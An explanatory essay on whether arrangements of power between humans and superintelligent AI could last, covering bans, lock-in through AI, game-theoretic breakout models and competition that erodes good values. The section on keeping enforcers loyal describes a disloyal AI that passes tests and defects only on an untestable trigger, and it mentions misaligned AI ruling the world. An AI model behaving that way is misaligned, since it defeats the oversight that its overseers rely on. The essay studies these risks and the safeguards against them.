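# Stable end states after superintelligence: candidate arrangements, what holds them together and how they fail

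## What a stable end state is and how to test for one

A stable end state is an arrangement of power between humans and AI that could last for centuries or longer, without another arrangement replacing it, once superintelligence exists or somebody could build it. Proposals range from a permanent worldwide ban on building superintelligence to government by one benevolent machine. Whether such an arrangement would last is a separate question from whether anyone should want it to.

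Superintelligence means AI much better than the best humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. Writers differ on where to set the bar. A draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), describes AI "substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks". *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2026) describes a system more capable than large organisations of humans. The difference matters politically because a ministry might still outmanoeuvre a machine cleverer than any one of its officials, but could hardly outmanoeuvre one cleverer than the whole ministry. Current systems already manage isolated feats. Genewein and colleagues mention a proof about the forced Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow, and draft patches for nearly a thousand security flaws in the Linux operating system. A superintelligence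 would have that kind of ability in almost every field.

Stability is the tendency of an arrangement to survive cheating, outside rivals, new technology and slow change in its own members. Game theory, the mathematics of strategic choice, has stricter terms. An equilibrium is a set of strategies from which no party gains by departing alone, and a single game can have several. *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative* (2026) uses two further concepts to analyze which equilibrium a system will reach. The basin of attraction of an equilibrium is the set of starting points from which the parties' step-by-step adjustments lead to it. An equilibrium is stochastically stable if, in the long run, the system still spends a non-negligible share of its time there as random errors become vanishingly rare. Stochastically stable equilibria are the most likely long-run outcomes, but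 the time needed to reach them can grow exponentially with the number of parties, and a harmful equilibrium may persist for a very long time before then. The fact that an arrangement has lasted a long time is therefore only weak evidence that it is the final one.

A stable order can still change a good deal on the surface. Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), an essay from a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, uses a definition of lock-in by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman. Under this definition, a feature of society locks in when uncertainty about its long-run form drops sharply. A society that alternates between boom and bust forever can count as locked in, and so can a constitution under which governments change.

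A stable outcome is not necessarily a good one. Human extinction is about as stable as an outcome can be. The formal treatment in *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative* therefore gives each equilibrium a separate welfare score, which might be the sum of everyone's prospects or the prospects of the worst-off party. An order in which a few people live splendidly and the rest barely survive can score well on the first measure and terribly on the second. Neither score indicates how long the order will last.

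Informal lists of AI futures tend not to distinguish the two. *Ranking the endgames of AI development* orders twelve outcomes by how desirable they are, from a world that respects all sentient beings to one an AI has optimised for suffering. When a commenter asked how stable the categories were, the author conceded that many were states likely to dominate the next few centuries or the next millennium, and that one, a major catastrophe, was hardly a state at all.

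The main candidates are these:

- Under a lasting international ban, states agree that nobody will build superintelligence and inspect one another to make sure.
- Under tool AI, people build powerful systems that answer questions or carry out bounded tasks, and humans keep the large decisions.
- One aligned superintelligence, meaning one whose goals match what humanity wants, governs or guards the world by its own judgement.
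- A state or small group rules everyone else through AI that obeys its orders.
- Several powers each command superintelligent AI and deter one another from attack.
- Many AI systems watch and restrain one another, so that none of them can take over.
- AI systems hold legal rights and trade with humans under a shared body of law.
- Humans own an economy that AI runs, and live on the income.

Some proposals aim only for a temporary arrangement, which still has to last as long as people need it. The draft treaty would postpone superintelligence, potentially for decades, until its signatories know how to build it safely. Forethought's *Viatopia* (2026) recommends steering towards a waystation, a society well placed to find a good future, because past designs for a perfect society look dystopian to later generations.

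### Where the question comes from

A basic term in this discussion is "singleton", which *What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005) defines as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. That agency can prevent any threat to its own supremacy, from inside or outside, and it controls major features of its domain, such as taxation and the division of territory. A singleton could be a world dictatorship, a democratic world republic or a superintelligent machine. It could also be a moral code whose followers favour one another so reliably that everyone else finds it worthwhile to join.

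Bostrom thought it more likely than not that intelligent life from Earth would end up in a singleton of some kind. A singleton is attractive because it can solve problems of global coordination, such as arms races, that independent powers may be unable to solve. He also thought that one might be "perpetually stable" if surveillance and other security technology let it suppress every internal challenge. That stability also makes a bad singleton so dangerous, because it lacks the outside pressures that act on a ruinous system in one state among many: rivals that overtake it, other countries its people can move to, and neighbours that offer a better example.

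In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord calls for "existential security", a condition in which the risk of destroying humanity's long-term potential is low and stays low. The catastrophes he considers include an unrecoverable dystopia as well as extinction, so a very durable tyranny would not meet his standard.

Researchers began meeting regularly on the subject in July 2025, at a workshop on "post-AGI civilizational equilibria". AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI at roughly human level in all domains. *Post-AGI Civilizational Equilibria Workshop at ICML 2025* (Schaeffer, 2025) names the organisers as David Duvenaud, Nora Ammann, Raymond Douglas and Jan Kulveit. In their announcement, *Upcoming workshop on Post-AGI Civilizational Equilibria*, they asked "which positive equilibria are stable, if any", whether future civilisations have several distinct basins of attraction,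 and whether giving each person a loyal AI would be enough to solve global coordination problems.

The Schwartz Reisman Institute's *David Duvenaud reflects on post-AGI workshop* describes a direct disagreement about stability on the first day. Morgan MacInnes, a political scientist, argued from history that technological competition can push states to cut back protections for their own citizens. Liam Patell replied with a model from evolutionary game theory in which an equilibrium that preserves citizens' welfare can emerge under certain conditions, such as when only two states compete. Joe Carlsmith's keynote asked whether cooperative values can survive against agents that put everything into replication.

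Duvenaud said afterwards that nobody had yet proposed "any especially plausible trajectory in which human interests are respected post-AGI". He worried that the event would make it look as though experts had the problem in hand. This is one organiser's judgement, and the field is very young. Ten of the thirteen talks on the Schwartz Reisman Institute's list run less than ten minutes. Others have since come to similar conclusions. Forethought complained in a January 2026 essay that almost no one had set out a positive vision of life after superintelligence. *Handing over humanity* (Teslo, November 2026) reports a conversation with someone building AI at a large laboratory who disliked the prospect of permanent rule by a benevolent machine but could see no other destination. That is one anecdote, though Teslo found the attitude common in San Francisco.

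The later workshops narrowed the question. *Upcoming Workshop on Post-AGI Economics, Culture, and Governance*, the call for the San Diego meeting on 3 December 2025, assumed that AI would transform society and that people could control or align it, and asked what would come next. Under those assumptions, any remaining danger to human interests would show that solving alignment does not by itself produce a good end state. The organisers scheduled a third meeting for Berkeley on 23 and 24 May 2026. Its announcement, *Upcoming Workshop on Post-AGI Civilizational Equilibria*, asked "What good stable states might we hope to reach" and listed topics including AIs as independent economic actors and political systems in a world that no longer needs human labour.

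### Why the yearly risk has to fall

Any constant annual risk of collapse makes collapse nearly certain over a long enough period. An arrangement with a 1 percent chance of collapsing each year has about a 37 percent chance of surviving a century (0.99^100) and less than a 1 percent chance of surviving five centuries. Cutting the annual risk to 0.1 percent only delays collapse, since the arrangement then has about the same 37 percent chance of lasting a thousand years.

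Now let the risk start at 1 percent and decline smoothly, halving every 20 years. The chance of surviving for ever is the product of all the yearly chances of survival:

(1 − r₀) × (1 − r₁) × (1 − r₂) × …, with rₜ = 0.01 × 2^(−t/20).

The yearly risks never add up to more than about 0.29, and the product of the yearly survival chances settles at about 0.75. Nearly all the danger falls in the first century. *What is existential security* quotes a similar example from Ord, in which the risk is 1 percent in the first century and shrinks by a tenth in each century after, giving humanity a better than 90 percent chance of never suffering an existential catastrophe. Ord describes the total risk as a budget that all generations have to share.

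For an arrangement to have a real chance of lasting indefinitely, its yearly risk has to fall fast enough that the risks add up to a finite total. If the risk runs 1/100, 1/101, 1/102 and so on, it falls every year, but the chance of surviving N years is 99/(99 + N), which is about 9 percent after a millennium and keeps falling towards zero. *What is existential security* points out one practical exception. If the universe itself sets a limit of, say, a trillion years, a constant risk of one in 100 trillion per year adds up to only about 1 percent.

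Ord gives two reasons why the risk would fall. Some work, such as building prudent institutions, protects many later periods at once, and the stock of dangerous inventions may run out. But falling computing costs could push the risk up. Genewein and colleagues estimate that the computing cost of a fixed AI task could fall at least fourfold a year. At that rate, a job that costs $1 billion today would cost about $250,000 in six years and just under $1,000 in ten. If an arrangement depends on dangerous AI being expensive, more and more people will be able to wreck it unless its safeguards improve faster than the price drops.

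### When one successful cheat is enough

Much of the yearly risk comes from parties who gain by breaking the rules. The standard model of this is the prisoner's dilemma, in which two powers, A and B, each choose between restraint and cheating. Each cell below gives A's payoff, then B's.

| | B restrains | B cheats |
|---|---|---|
| A restrains | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| A cheats | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

Let T be the temptation payoff of 5, R the reward of 3 for mutual restraint, and P the punishment payoff of 1 when both sides cheat. In a single round, each side does better by cheating, whatever the other does, so both cheat and both get 1.

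Repetition can rescue restraint. Let both sides follow a simple rule: restrain until the other cheats, then cheat for ever after. Let w be the weight that a party gives to the next round relative to the present one, so that a patient party has a w close to 1. Lasting restraint is worth R/(1 − w). Cheating now is worth T + wP/(1 − w), a single good round and then permanent punishment. Restraint is at least as good when

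w ≥ (T − R)/(T − P) = (5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = 0.5.

Parties that care enough about the future can therefore keep an agreement without a government to enforce it. This is not guaranteed, because mutual cheating is also an equilibrium.

The argument assumes a later round in which defectors can be punished, and superintelligence may remove that round. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) observes that before anyone has superintelligence, the United States and China could both gain from a binding promise to share power, because each might prefer a guaranteed 20 percent of future power to a 20 percent chance of all of it. Once one side has superintelligence, it no longer has an incentive to share. A breakout is a defection that aims to reach superintelligence before the others can respond, and if it succeeds, they can no longer punish the defector.

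The model needs only a small change to include this. Suppose that a cheat succeeds with probability 1 − q and then collects T in every round for ever. With probability q the other side catches it in time, and both fall back to P for ever. Restraint pays R for ever. Each of these streams lasts equally long, so the factor 1/(1 − w) cancels, and what remains is

R ≥ (1 − q)T + qP, or q ≥ (T − R)/(T − P).

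The fraction is the same as before, but it is now the minimum required chance of catching a cheat, and patience no longer matters. A party that cares about the distant future has as much reason to cheat as an impatient one, since the gains from winning also last. The required chance is 0.5 when T, the value of victory, is 5. It is 17/19, or about 0.89, when T is 20, and 0.98 when T is 100.

Harsher penalties can make up for weaker detection. With T at 20, lowering the punishment payoff from 1 to −20 reduces the required chance of detection to about 0.43, provided the other side can inflict that punishment on a power so close to superintelligence.

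Fear of the technology also changes the payoffs. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) models states that choose between racing and pausing, using a risk parameter of 15 percent based on expert surveys. If any race in the single-round game above, by one side or both, carries a 15 percent chance of a catastrophe worth −20 to each side, cheating on a restrained rival yields 1.25, less than the 3 from restraint. Against a rival who cheats, cheating is still better than restraint, yielding −2.15 rather than −3. Each side therefore wants to pause only if the other does, which corresponds to what the paper calls the Trust Game. If the winner's prize rises from 5 to 20, cheating on a restrained rival yields 14, and racing becomes the only stable outcome, as in the scenario the paper calls "Preemption". Whether a pause can hold therefore depends heavily on how large governments believe the prize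 is and how dangerous they believe racing is, and those beliefs can change faster than any treaty.

### Four tests

The same four tests apply to every candidate, and a tyranny may pass them all.

One test is whether the arrangement can survive cheating by its own members. The catch-the-cheat condition gives the minimum chance of being caught that will deter members who weigh the odds. Some members will not weigh them, or will misjudge them, and may cheat anyway. If the other members catch each breakout with probability 0.89, the chance that they catch ten in a row is about 0.31. A stable arrangement therefore has to keep attempts rare as well as detect them reliably.

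One test is whether the arrangement can survive outside rivals, since a power that never joined isn't bound by its agreements. Under Bostrom's definition, a government of the whole Earth would not be a singleton if independent space colonies lay within reach. Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* describes two ways to remove the threat. One group can dominate the world, or defence can become so much easier than attack that a balance of power holds indefinitely.

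One test of an end state is whether it can survive new technology. Genewein and colleagues think human-level AI may begin a series of transformations, rather than the single jump many people picture. Safeguards designed for an early transformation may be useless against later ones. Forethought expects the transformations to stop eventually, at a "technological maturity" where society has discovered essentially everything it can. If so, the test is hardest to pass in the early decades, when the falling-risk calculation also puts most of the danger.

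A stable arrangement must be able to survive internal change. Rulers die, and their successors want other things. AI might remove this source of change by preserving an institution's founding aims in digital form. Without such help, an arrangement can fail even if it has no enemies. A ban on superintelligence may lapse because the generation that feared it has died, or a council of human overseers may keep signing what its machines draft long after its members have stopped reading it.

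## How AI could make a political order last

In *AGI and Lock-in*, Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2022) argue that AI could let an institution pursue the same aims for millions of years, and perhaps trillions, by removing the internal causes of change and most of the external ones. The institution's founders would store their values digitally and keep copies to correct any errors. They would build AI to interpret and enforce those values and to suppress threats from inside and outside. This would require AI that does every relevant task at least as well and as cheaply as any particular human, but not superintelligence.

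The values could be of many kinds, such as democratic voting, a ban on a class of weapons, reverence for one religion or the wishes of a particular group of people. Finnveden and colleagues make a claim about what founders could build if a large majority of the world's economic and military powers backed them. They discuss only briefly how likely anyone is to try.

### Why past regimes ended

Finnveden and colleagues attribute much of the instability of past states to foreign intervention, ageing and death, new technology, and rebellion. Foreign powers ended Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" after 12 years and the Aztec empire after about a century. The printing press helped Protestantism to spread. Coups succeed when soldiers join them or stand aside. AI, or the world it helps to create, might remove each of these causes. A world government would have no foreign enemies, software would not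 die, major inventions would eventually run out, and an army of loyal machines would not mutiny.

A ruler's death probably threatens a regime less than one would expect. Geddes, Wright and Frantz point out that when a ruler falls, someone from the same leadership group may take over, and *When Dictators Die* (Kendall-Taylor and Frantz, 2016) found that this usually happens when an autocrat dies in office. *What happens when ailing dictators die?*, the pair's 2016 summary in Good Authority, gives figures for all 79 autocrats who died in office of natural causes between 1946 and 2012. The regime was intact a year later in 87 percent of cases and five years later in 76 percent, compared with 43 and 32 percent after other kinds of exit, such as coups, revolts and term limits. Part of the gap comes from selection, because the elite had chosen not to overthrow the rulers who died in office. Finnveden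 and colleagues cite an estimate by Anders Sandberg that the average dictator would hold power only four years longer without ageing.

A regime can outlive its leader and still change its aims, however. The economist Bryan Caplan argues that succession was by far the biggest source of ideological change in the communist Soviet Union and China. An undying ruler might therefore do more to keep a regime's aims constant than to keep the regime in power. The exception is highly personal regimes without a strong party or military behind them, which collapsed on the leader's death in 22 percent of cases, compared with 6 percent for institutionalised regimes.

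Premodern states seem to have weakened from within as they aged. Washington State University's *Aging societies more vulnerable to collapse* describes a study of 324 such states over five millennia, which found that the risk of a state ending rose steeply for about two centuries and then levelled off. The archaeologist Tim Kohler thinks conquest and coups are often only triggers, and that their effect depends on a society's internal condition. *Retrodicting the rise, spread, and fall of large-scale states* presents a computer model of Old World agrarian states. About 30 percent of the simulated states collapse from within as their elites run out of opportunities, and growing rivals annex the rest. The largest empires, which few rivals can invade, all collapse from within. If the pattern holds for a world government, which would have no foreign enemies, its main danger would be internal decay.

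### Copying values without loss

Suppose that an institution keeps several copies of its founding record. Each copy has a probability p = 0.001 of going wrong in any one period, and the copies fail independently. At the end of each period a machine compares them and overwrites them all with the majority version. With three copies, the majority fails if at least two copies do:

3p²(1 − p) + p³ ≈ 0.000003, or about 3 in a million.

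With five copies, at least three have to fail:

10p³(1 − p)² + 5p⁴(1 − p) + p⁵ ≈ 0.00000001, or about one in a hundred million.

The chance of losing the record at some point then depends on how long the institution has to keep it:

| Copies | In one period | In a million periods | In a billion periods |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 1,000 | practically certain | practically certain |
| 3 | 3 in a million | 95% | practically certain |
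| 5 | 1 in 100 million | 1% | practically certain |
| 7 | 3.5 in 100 billion | 0.0035% | 3.4% |
| 9 | 1.3 in 10 trillion | 0.00001% | 0.013% |

Any fixed number of copies fails eventually, but the institution can keep adding more. If it starts with five and adds two every million periods, the risk falls so fast that the chance of ever losing the record stays at about 1 percent. Finnveden and colleagues note that codes more efficient than whole copies can protect a long message with storage that is only a small constant multiple of the message's length. Engineers can protect a calculation by running each part on several machines and passing on the most common answer. A calculation of w operations then takes a number of operations proportional to w log w. The institution still has to replace its hardware as it wears out.

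These figures assume that copies are corrupted independently. Let c be the probability per period that a single cause corrupts every copy at once. The chance of losing the record in a given period is roughly c plus the figure in the table, so adding copies cannot bring it below c. If c is one in a million, a record with five copies is lost about a hundred times as often as the table implies, and the chance of losing it within a million periods is about 64 percent. A thousand copies would only lower that to 63 percent.

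Keeping copies of the AI far apart protects against some shared causes of failure. A meteor that destroys one data centre won't damage the others, and an AI civilisation with nuclear power could survive the years of darkened skies after a giant impact or eruption. But distance doesn't protect against a faulty update that reaches every site, or an attacker who finds the same security hole in every copy. It also doesn't help if training gave the AI a slightly different goal from the one its founders meant, because error correction will preserve the wrong goal.

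### Applying old values to new cases

Even an accurately stored record can be open to interpretation. Nobody can ask the people who wrote the Bible about technologies they never imagined, and the text preserves too little of their thinking to show how they would have answered. Finnveden and colleagues therefore propose storing whole minds. These might be software emulations of human brains, if emulation becomes possible, or AI systems that had worked through a long list of difficult cases with the founders. When a new dispute arose, the institution would start a fresh copy of the stored mind, brief it and ask for a ruling. Forethought compares this to conjuring up the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton to interpret the US Constitution.

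A fresh copy of an AI judge has had no time to drift, but the briefing it receives may change its mind. Suppose, for example, that a constitution promises one vote to every person. Counting software minds as persons would let whoever copies themselves fastest win every election, while not counting them might exclude most of the population. A judge would have to learn a great deal about such a world before ruling, and two copies that learned the same facts in a different order might disagree. Finnveden and colleagues propose briefing many copies in different ways and having them debate the question, while less-informed copies check the reasoning of better-informed ones.

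These checks catch errors caused by how a particular copy was briefed, but they are weaker against flaws in reasoning that all the copies share. If one copy accepts a bad argument, the rest probably will too. To prevent this, an institution could forbid its AI to study philosophy, or halt technological progress so that unfamiliar cases never arose. Finnveden and colleagues are especially confident that an order could remain stable for millions of years on Earth, because that is compatible with complete stagnation. But new technology often raises philosophical questions, so avoiding those questions may mean giving up the technology too, and a civilisation that never develops space travel cannot outlive its planet.

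### Keeping the enforcers loyal

The AI systems must also be motivated to carry out the rulings. Finnveden and colleagues are less certain about achieving this than about storage or defence, and they acknowledge that nobody yet knows how to align advanced AI. They suspect that enough time and effort would solve the problem. Engineers could give an AI fewer competing desires than a human has, test it in many simulated crises and inspect its internal computations. Finnveden and colleagues think that if nobody solves alignment and AI keeps advancing, misaligned AI will probably rule the world, so ordinary human politics would not continue in that case either.

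An AI that starts out loyal may not stay loyal. Humans seem to store their values as a mass of intuitions and habits of thought that experience can alter, and AI may be similar. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* describes a regime that limits how much any one system learns by keeping a snapshot of a perfectly loyal model and continually replacing its AI workforce with fresh copies. For work that takes long experience, such as research, Finnveden and colleagues suggest having less-experienced copies approve each new insight or design.

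A disloyal AI could pass every test and turn on the institution only when it saw a signal that its testers cannot produce, such as the factors of a certain very large number, which are easy to check but extremely hard to find. Finnveden and colleagues suggest supervising an AI whenever it meets a kind of input that nobody has been able to test, and otherwise relying on reading its computations. They think it more likely than not that an institution willing to pay for it could eventually develop AI transparent enough for this, though they have not proved that they have found every source of drift.

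The economist Robin Hanson is more sceptical. In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In* (Overcoming Bias, 2022), a review of a book by the philosopher William MacAskill, he points out that firms, clubs, cities and nations are roughly immortal but often change their values greatly. He adds that software is also immortal but "consistently rots". His examples show that immortality is not enough to preserve values. They are weaker evidence that frequent resets would fail to do so, because no city can restore its citizens from a backup. Software usually rots because the systems around it change while the code stays the same, which is also a problem for any institution that wants to preserve old values in a changing world. Nobody has yet run an institution that uses such resets, so neither side has direct evidence.

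### Rebels and rivals

Once loyal AI does all the essential work, strikes and desertion cannot bring the institution down, so opponents have to attack it. Finnveden and colleagues consider an extreme precaution, assigning an AI to watch each person. In 2022, renting eight advanced AI chips cost about $10 an hour, and those chips probably matched or exceeded the computing power of a human brain. Watching eight billion people at that price would cost about $700 trillion a year, several times the world's economic output. The price of computing has historically fallen by a factor of 6 to 300 per decade, so after ten years the same surveillance might cost between $2.3 trillion and $117 trillion a year.

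They doubt that an institution would need to go so far. It would mainly have to stop others from acquiring weapons of mass destruction, building a rival power or leaving for unclaimed parts of space. They are most uncertain about cybersecurity, because centralisation might let a hack do worldwide damage.

The argument about rebels depends on an institution already dominating everyone else. Hanson objects that MacAskill assumes such a takeover without showing how it would happen. The only scenario Hanson finds remotely adequate is Bostrom's, in which a single AI very quickly outgrows the rest of the world, and he doubts that one too. If rivals have comparable technology, they can conquer an order or force it to change to avoid conquest. Japan, for example, had almost completely suppressed guns but rearmed after an American fleet arrived in 1853.

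Forethought describes how rivals could lock in an agreement without a dominant power. Two countries could build all their military and police AI to obey a treaty, if each could inspect the other's systems well enough to confirm this. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* notes that such a treaty could bind both sides even after both regretted it. Rivals could also coexist behind strong defences. Star systems might be so hard to conquer that whoever settled them first could keep them indefinitely, whereas castles and trenches gave defenders only a temporary advantage.

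Alien civilisations are the only rivals that no institution on Earth can suppress in advance. Overcoming Bias estimates that they will first compete with us in roughly a billion years, so a political order could last a very long time but not forever. Leaving aliens aside, Finnveden and colleagues think it more likely than not that a society could remain stable for a trillion years.

### From feasible to likely

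Finnveden and colleagues offer some reasons why people might use these methods. If society has a fixed chance each year of entering a permanently stable state, it will eventually enter one. A society made rich by AI could spend heavily on stability. And if AI speeds up wars and inventions enough, leaders may need far more stable institutions just to live out their own lifetimes. They think the largest obstacle is getting different powers to agree.

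A government could make its rule last by extending it in stages. In his 2025 essay for Forethought, MacAskill describes "lock-in escape velocity", in which a government secures its power for 10 years, uses that time to secure another 20, then another 40, and so on. Seventeen such terms would last more than a million years. If each term has a 10 percent chance of failure, the government has about a 17 percent chance of completing all seventeen. If the chance starts at 10 percent and halves with every term, the government has about an 81 percent chance of lasting forever.

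MacAskill uses the broader term "persistent path-dependence" for events that could easily have gone otherwise, and whose effects last for a meaningful fraction of civilisation's lifetime and predictably change how good the future is. This can happen even if no one freezes a constitution. After a race to superintelligence, governments might change many times and still differ according to who won. People might also entrench the moral views of their time without any central plan, by choosing the preferences of the AI systems and children that come after them. MacAskill estimates, as a personal judgement, that the expected variance in the future's value, a measure of how widely the possible outcomes spread, will fall by about a third this century, mostly for reasons other than human extinction or AI takeover.

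## How competition erodes costly restraints

Almost every arrangement for living with superintelligence requires somebody to give something up. Signatories to a ban forgo the wealth and military strength that the technology would bring, and an organisation that waits for human approval acts more slowly than one that doesn't. Those who avoid such sacrifices can use what they save to grow, and will gradually own more of the world than those who keep making them. This can happen even if nobody attacks or changes their mind.

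Suppose that a group with 1 percent of the world's resources reinvests everything and grows by 100 percent a year. Everyone else spends a little on leisure, caution or care for the weak, and grows by 90 percent. Each year the ratio of the group's holdings to everyone else's rises by a factor of 2/1.9, or about 1.053. The ratio starts at 1 to 99, so the two sides are equal when

(2/1.9)^t = 99, which gives t = ln 99 / ln(2/1.9) ≈ 90 years.

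After another 90 years the group holds 99 percent. Everyone else is far richer than at the start, but can no longer outvote, outspend or outfight the group.

Selection of this kind works faster when the whole economy grows faster. If the group grew by 3 percent a year and the majority by 2.7 percent, the majority would again be giving up a tenth of its growth, but the group would need almost 1,600 years to catch up. Few political orders have lasted long enough for such a small difference to matter. If AI doubled the economy every year, giving up a tenth of growth could decide who was in charge within a lifetime.

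### What good values cost

In *Video and transcript of talk on can goodness compete*, Joe Carlsmith gives several reasons why good values might lose out in competition. He thinks biological humans will eventually be worse than AI at nearly all work, but that human values could still survive because AI could work on humans' behalf, much as a security guard protects the children of the parents who hire him. Developers may also find it harder to aim AI at goodness than at something easy to measure, such as clicks. Carlsmith assumes for the sake of argument that they solve this problem too, and asks whether good values would still put their holders at a disadvantage.

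Some contests leave everyone worse off. If two parties each burn 30 percent of a territory's resources in a race to claim it, they may arrive together and split the remaining 40 percent instead of the whole. Arms races have the same structure. Carlsmith is fairly optimistic about these cases, because every party would prefer a deal, and better technology may make promises easier to trust.

He is more worried about failures of the "strategy-stealing assumption", a term he takes from the AI researcher Paul Christiano. The assumption is that agents with good values have no built-in disadvantage, since they can copy whatever their rivals do. For example, a utilitarian competing with a machine whose only goal is to make paperclips can gather resources just as ruthlessly. The two need to differ only in how they eventually use those resources.

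Carlsmith's counterexample is the "locust", an agent that wants only to grow and consume resources as fast as possible, for instance by turning everything into more locusts. A paperclip maximiser has a reason to save a galaxy, because it needs the material for paperclips, but a locust would burn the galaxy to reach the next one 1 percent faster. Rivals who wanted the galaxy for something else couldn't copy this strategy without destroying what they were competing for. They couldn't negotiate a truce either, because the locust doesn't value what the truce would save.

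Good agents may have other handicaps. They may refuse to lie or steal, or reject a winning strategy because it involves suffering or tyranny. They may have to protect frail humans, and may spend time thinking while others act. Liberal societies have done well over the past hundred years, but Carlsmith thinks this covers too few of the possible political systems to show that liberal ones will always win.

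He admits that the locust is a slightly unfair example, because he searched all possible values for one that would beat good ones. A dangerous competitor could be possible in theory without anyone ever creating it. But selection could push a population towards locust-like values by small steps, if agents that value power a little more for its own sake tend to gain more of it.

Carlsmith is also unsure how bad a world of locusts would be. They would probably need great intelligence to build spaceships and fight one another, and if any sufficiently sophisticated mind is conscious, they would be too. Their world might be as varied as an ecosystem. He compares the question to how one feels about nature, which contains much suffering. He thinks unrestrained competition is too likely to be terrible for anyone to simply allow it.

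### Whether states can afford to treat people well

Competition between states already affects how their citizens live. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) describes states as guarding their relative power because no central authority protects them. MacInnes, Garfinkel and Dafoe (2024), in *Anarchy as Architect*, argue that this competition shapes states' internal institutions as well as their armies. States with uncompetitive institutions lose ground or copy their rivals, so competitive institutions spread whether or not they are good to live under. According to Schaeffer's notes on MacInnes's workshop talk, even a seemingly benign technology can therefore reduce welfare if it makes institutions that restrict welfare more competitive.

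Suppose, as an invented example, that a state survives only if it is at least 90 percent as strong as its strongest rival.

| | Welfare before | Strength before | Welfare after | Strength after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free republic | 8 | 10 | 9 | 11 |
| Police state | 3 | 8 | 3 | 14 |

Before the new technology, a state needs a strength of 9 to survive, so only the republic does. The technology makes the republic happier and stronger, but it helps the police state far more. A state now needs a strength of 12.6 to survive, so the republic no longer does.

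The argument assumes that competition is severe enough to eliminate or transform the weak, and that the most competitive institutions are worse for citizens. History supports the first assumption more than the second. Spruyt (1994), in *Institutional selection in international relations*, argues that sovereign territorial states had an advantage over other political forms partly because they rationalised their economies and could wage war more effectively. A statistical comparison of theories about why societies became more complex, described in UCLA Anderson Review, covered 35 areas in ten regions of the world and found that military technology and the intensity of warfare had the strongest effect of the factors tested. But more complex societies are not necessarily worse for their citizens, and a state that can tax and fight well may also build roads and courts.

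Military technology can also favour ordinary people. Bronze was scarce, so a small warrior elite could control the best weapons. Broadstreet's *Blood and Iron* reports Josiah Ober and Walter Scheidel's view that iron, which was easier to obtain, made it harder for elites to monopolise violence. The great empires of the eastern Mediterranean shrank or collapsed around 1200 BCE, and smaller and more varied states took their place. The worry is that AI could instead concentrate power, as bronze did, if whoever controls the machines no longer needs many soldiers. Schaeffer was unimpressed by the general argument, and wondered in his notes whether the talk was "full of platitudes" or clearly wrong.

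According to the Schwartz Reisman Institute, Liam Patell drew on evolutionary game theory for his counterexample, in which two competing states keep treating their citizens well. The field studies how strategies spread when the success of each depends on what others are doing. It began in biology, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Evolutionary Game Theory* (2002) notes that it can also describe cultural change.

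In the table above, a police state is equally strong whatever its rivals do. In an evolutionary game, it may lose its advantage if its rival becomes a police state too. Both states then have miserable citizens and neither has gained on the other, so each may do better by treating its people well for as long as the other does.

A simple extension of the earlier prisoner's dilemma, which is not Patell's own model, shows why the number of states could matter. Each of n states gets R = 3 a round while all of them treat their citizens well, and P = 1 once all of them have turned harsh. A state that turns harsh first gains an extra 2 at the expense of each rival before they respond, so its temptation payoff is T = 3 + 2(n − 1). Good treatment can last if the weight w that states give to the next round satisfies

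w ≥ (T − R)/(T − P) = 2(n − 1)/2n = (n − 1)/n.

Two states need a w of at least 0.5, five need 0.8 and ten need 0.9. Having more states also makes it more likely that one will turn harsh for domestic reasons. If each has a 5 percent chance of doing so in a given decade, the chance that none does is 90 percent with two states and 60 percent with ten.

Both sides of the dispute could be right, because competition can degrade welfare, as MacInnes and his co-authors argue, even if there is an equilibrium in which it doesn't. Two states might not reach that better equilibrium, since mutual harshness is an equilibrium too. They would also need to keep a third competitor from arising and to respond before a harsh rival's lead became decisive.

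### Forbidding the winning strategy

The threat of retaliation in kind would not deter locusts, because they like arms races. Carlsmith's answer is to stop anyone from creating them or to keep them from growing powerful. This might involve limits on reproduction, space settlement, military build-up or technological progress.

Such limits could be easier to enforce if they came early. In the example of the group that grows by 100 percent a year, the majority could keep everyone's share constant by taking 5 percent of the group's holdings each year, which would reduce the group's growth to the majority's 90 percent (2 × 0.95 = 1.9). At first, the group would hold only 1 percent of the world's total. If the majority waited 50 years, the group would hold about 12 percent and might be able to refuse. The majority would also have to keep collecting for as long as the group could outgrow it.

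A power capable of enforcing controls on competition could do a lot of damage. Carlsmith compares it to Cronus, the Greek god who ate his children because a prophecy warned that one would overthrow him. People who support such controls tend to imagine their favourite version, but they may get a totalitarian state or a stagnant one that suppresses every newcomer. The controls also have to work inside the enforcing institution, where officials or AI systems that seek power may win promotion over those that don't. The methods of lock-in described earlier might prevent this, but they would make badly chosen controls just as hard to remove as good ones.

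An audience member suggested banning locusts and leaving everyone else free. Carlsmith agreed that this would help if few kinds of values had a dangerous advantage, but he wanted to check each of the other handicaps first. Another audience member pointed out that liberal democracies already put targeted limits on capitalism. Carlsmith accepted that his conclusion came close to recommending the right mix of freedom and control.

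A civilisation that restrained its own growth might also lose to aliens that didn't, though Carlsmith guesses that life is too rare for humanity ever to meet any.

### Resources that somebody already holds

The growth arithmetic assumes that there is always more to acquire. Ninety years of doubling would multiply the fast group's holdings by about 10^27, and the group would probably run out of resources to acquire long before then. Suppose that the world's total resources can grow only a trillionfold. Growth then ends after about 43 years, when the group holds roughly 8 percent. If everyone can defend what they have, the group keeps the large gains from its single-mindedness, but its share stays at 8 percent and the others still control most of the world.

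Expansion into space would also weaken the effect. The speed of light limits how fast anyone can spread, so the volume within reach grows at most with the cube of time, and exponential growth has to stop. If two groups set out in different directions and one travels 10 percent faster, it reaches about 33 percent more volume (1.1³ ≈ 1.33), however long they travel.

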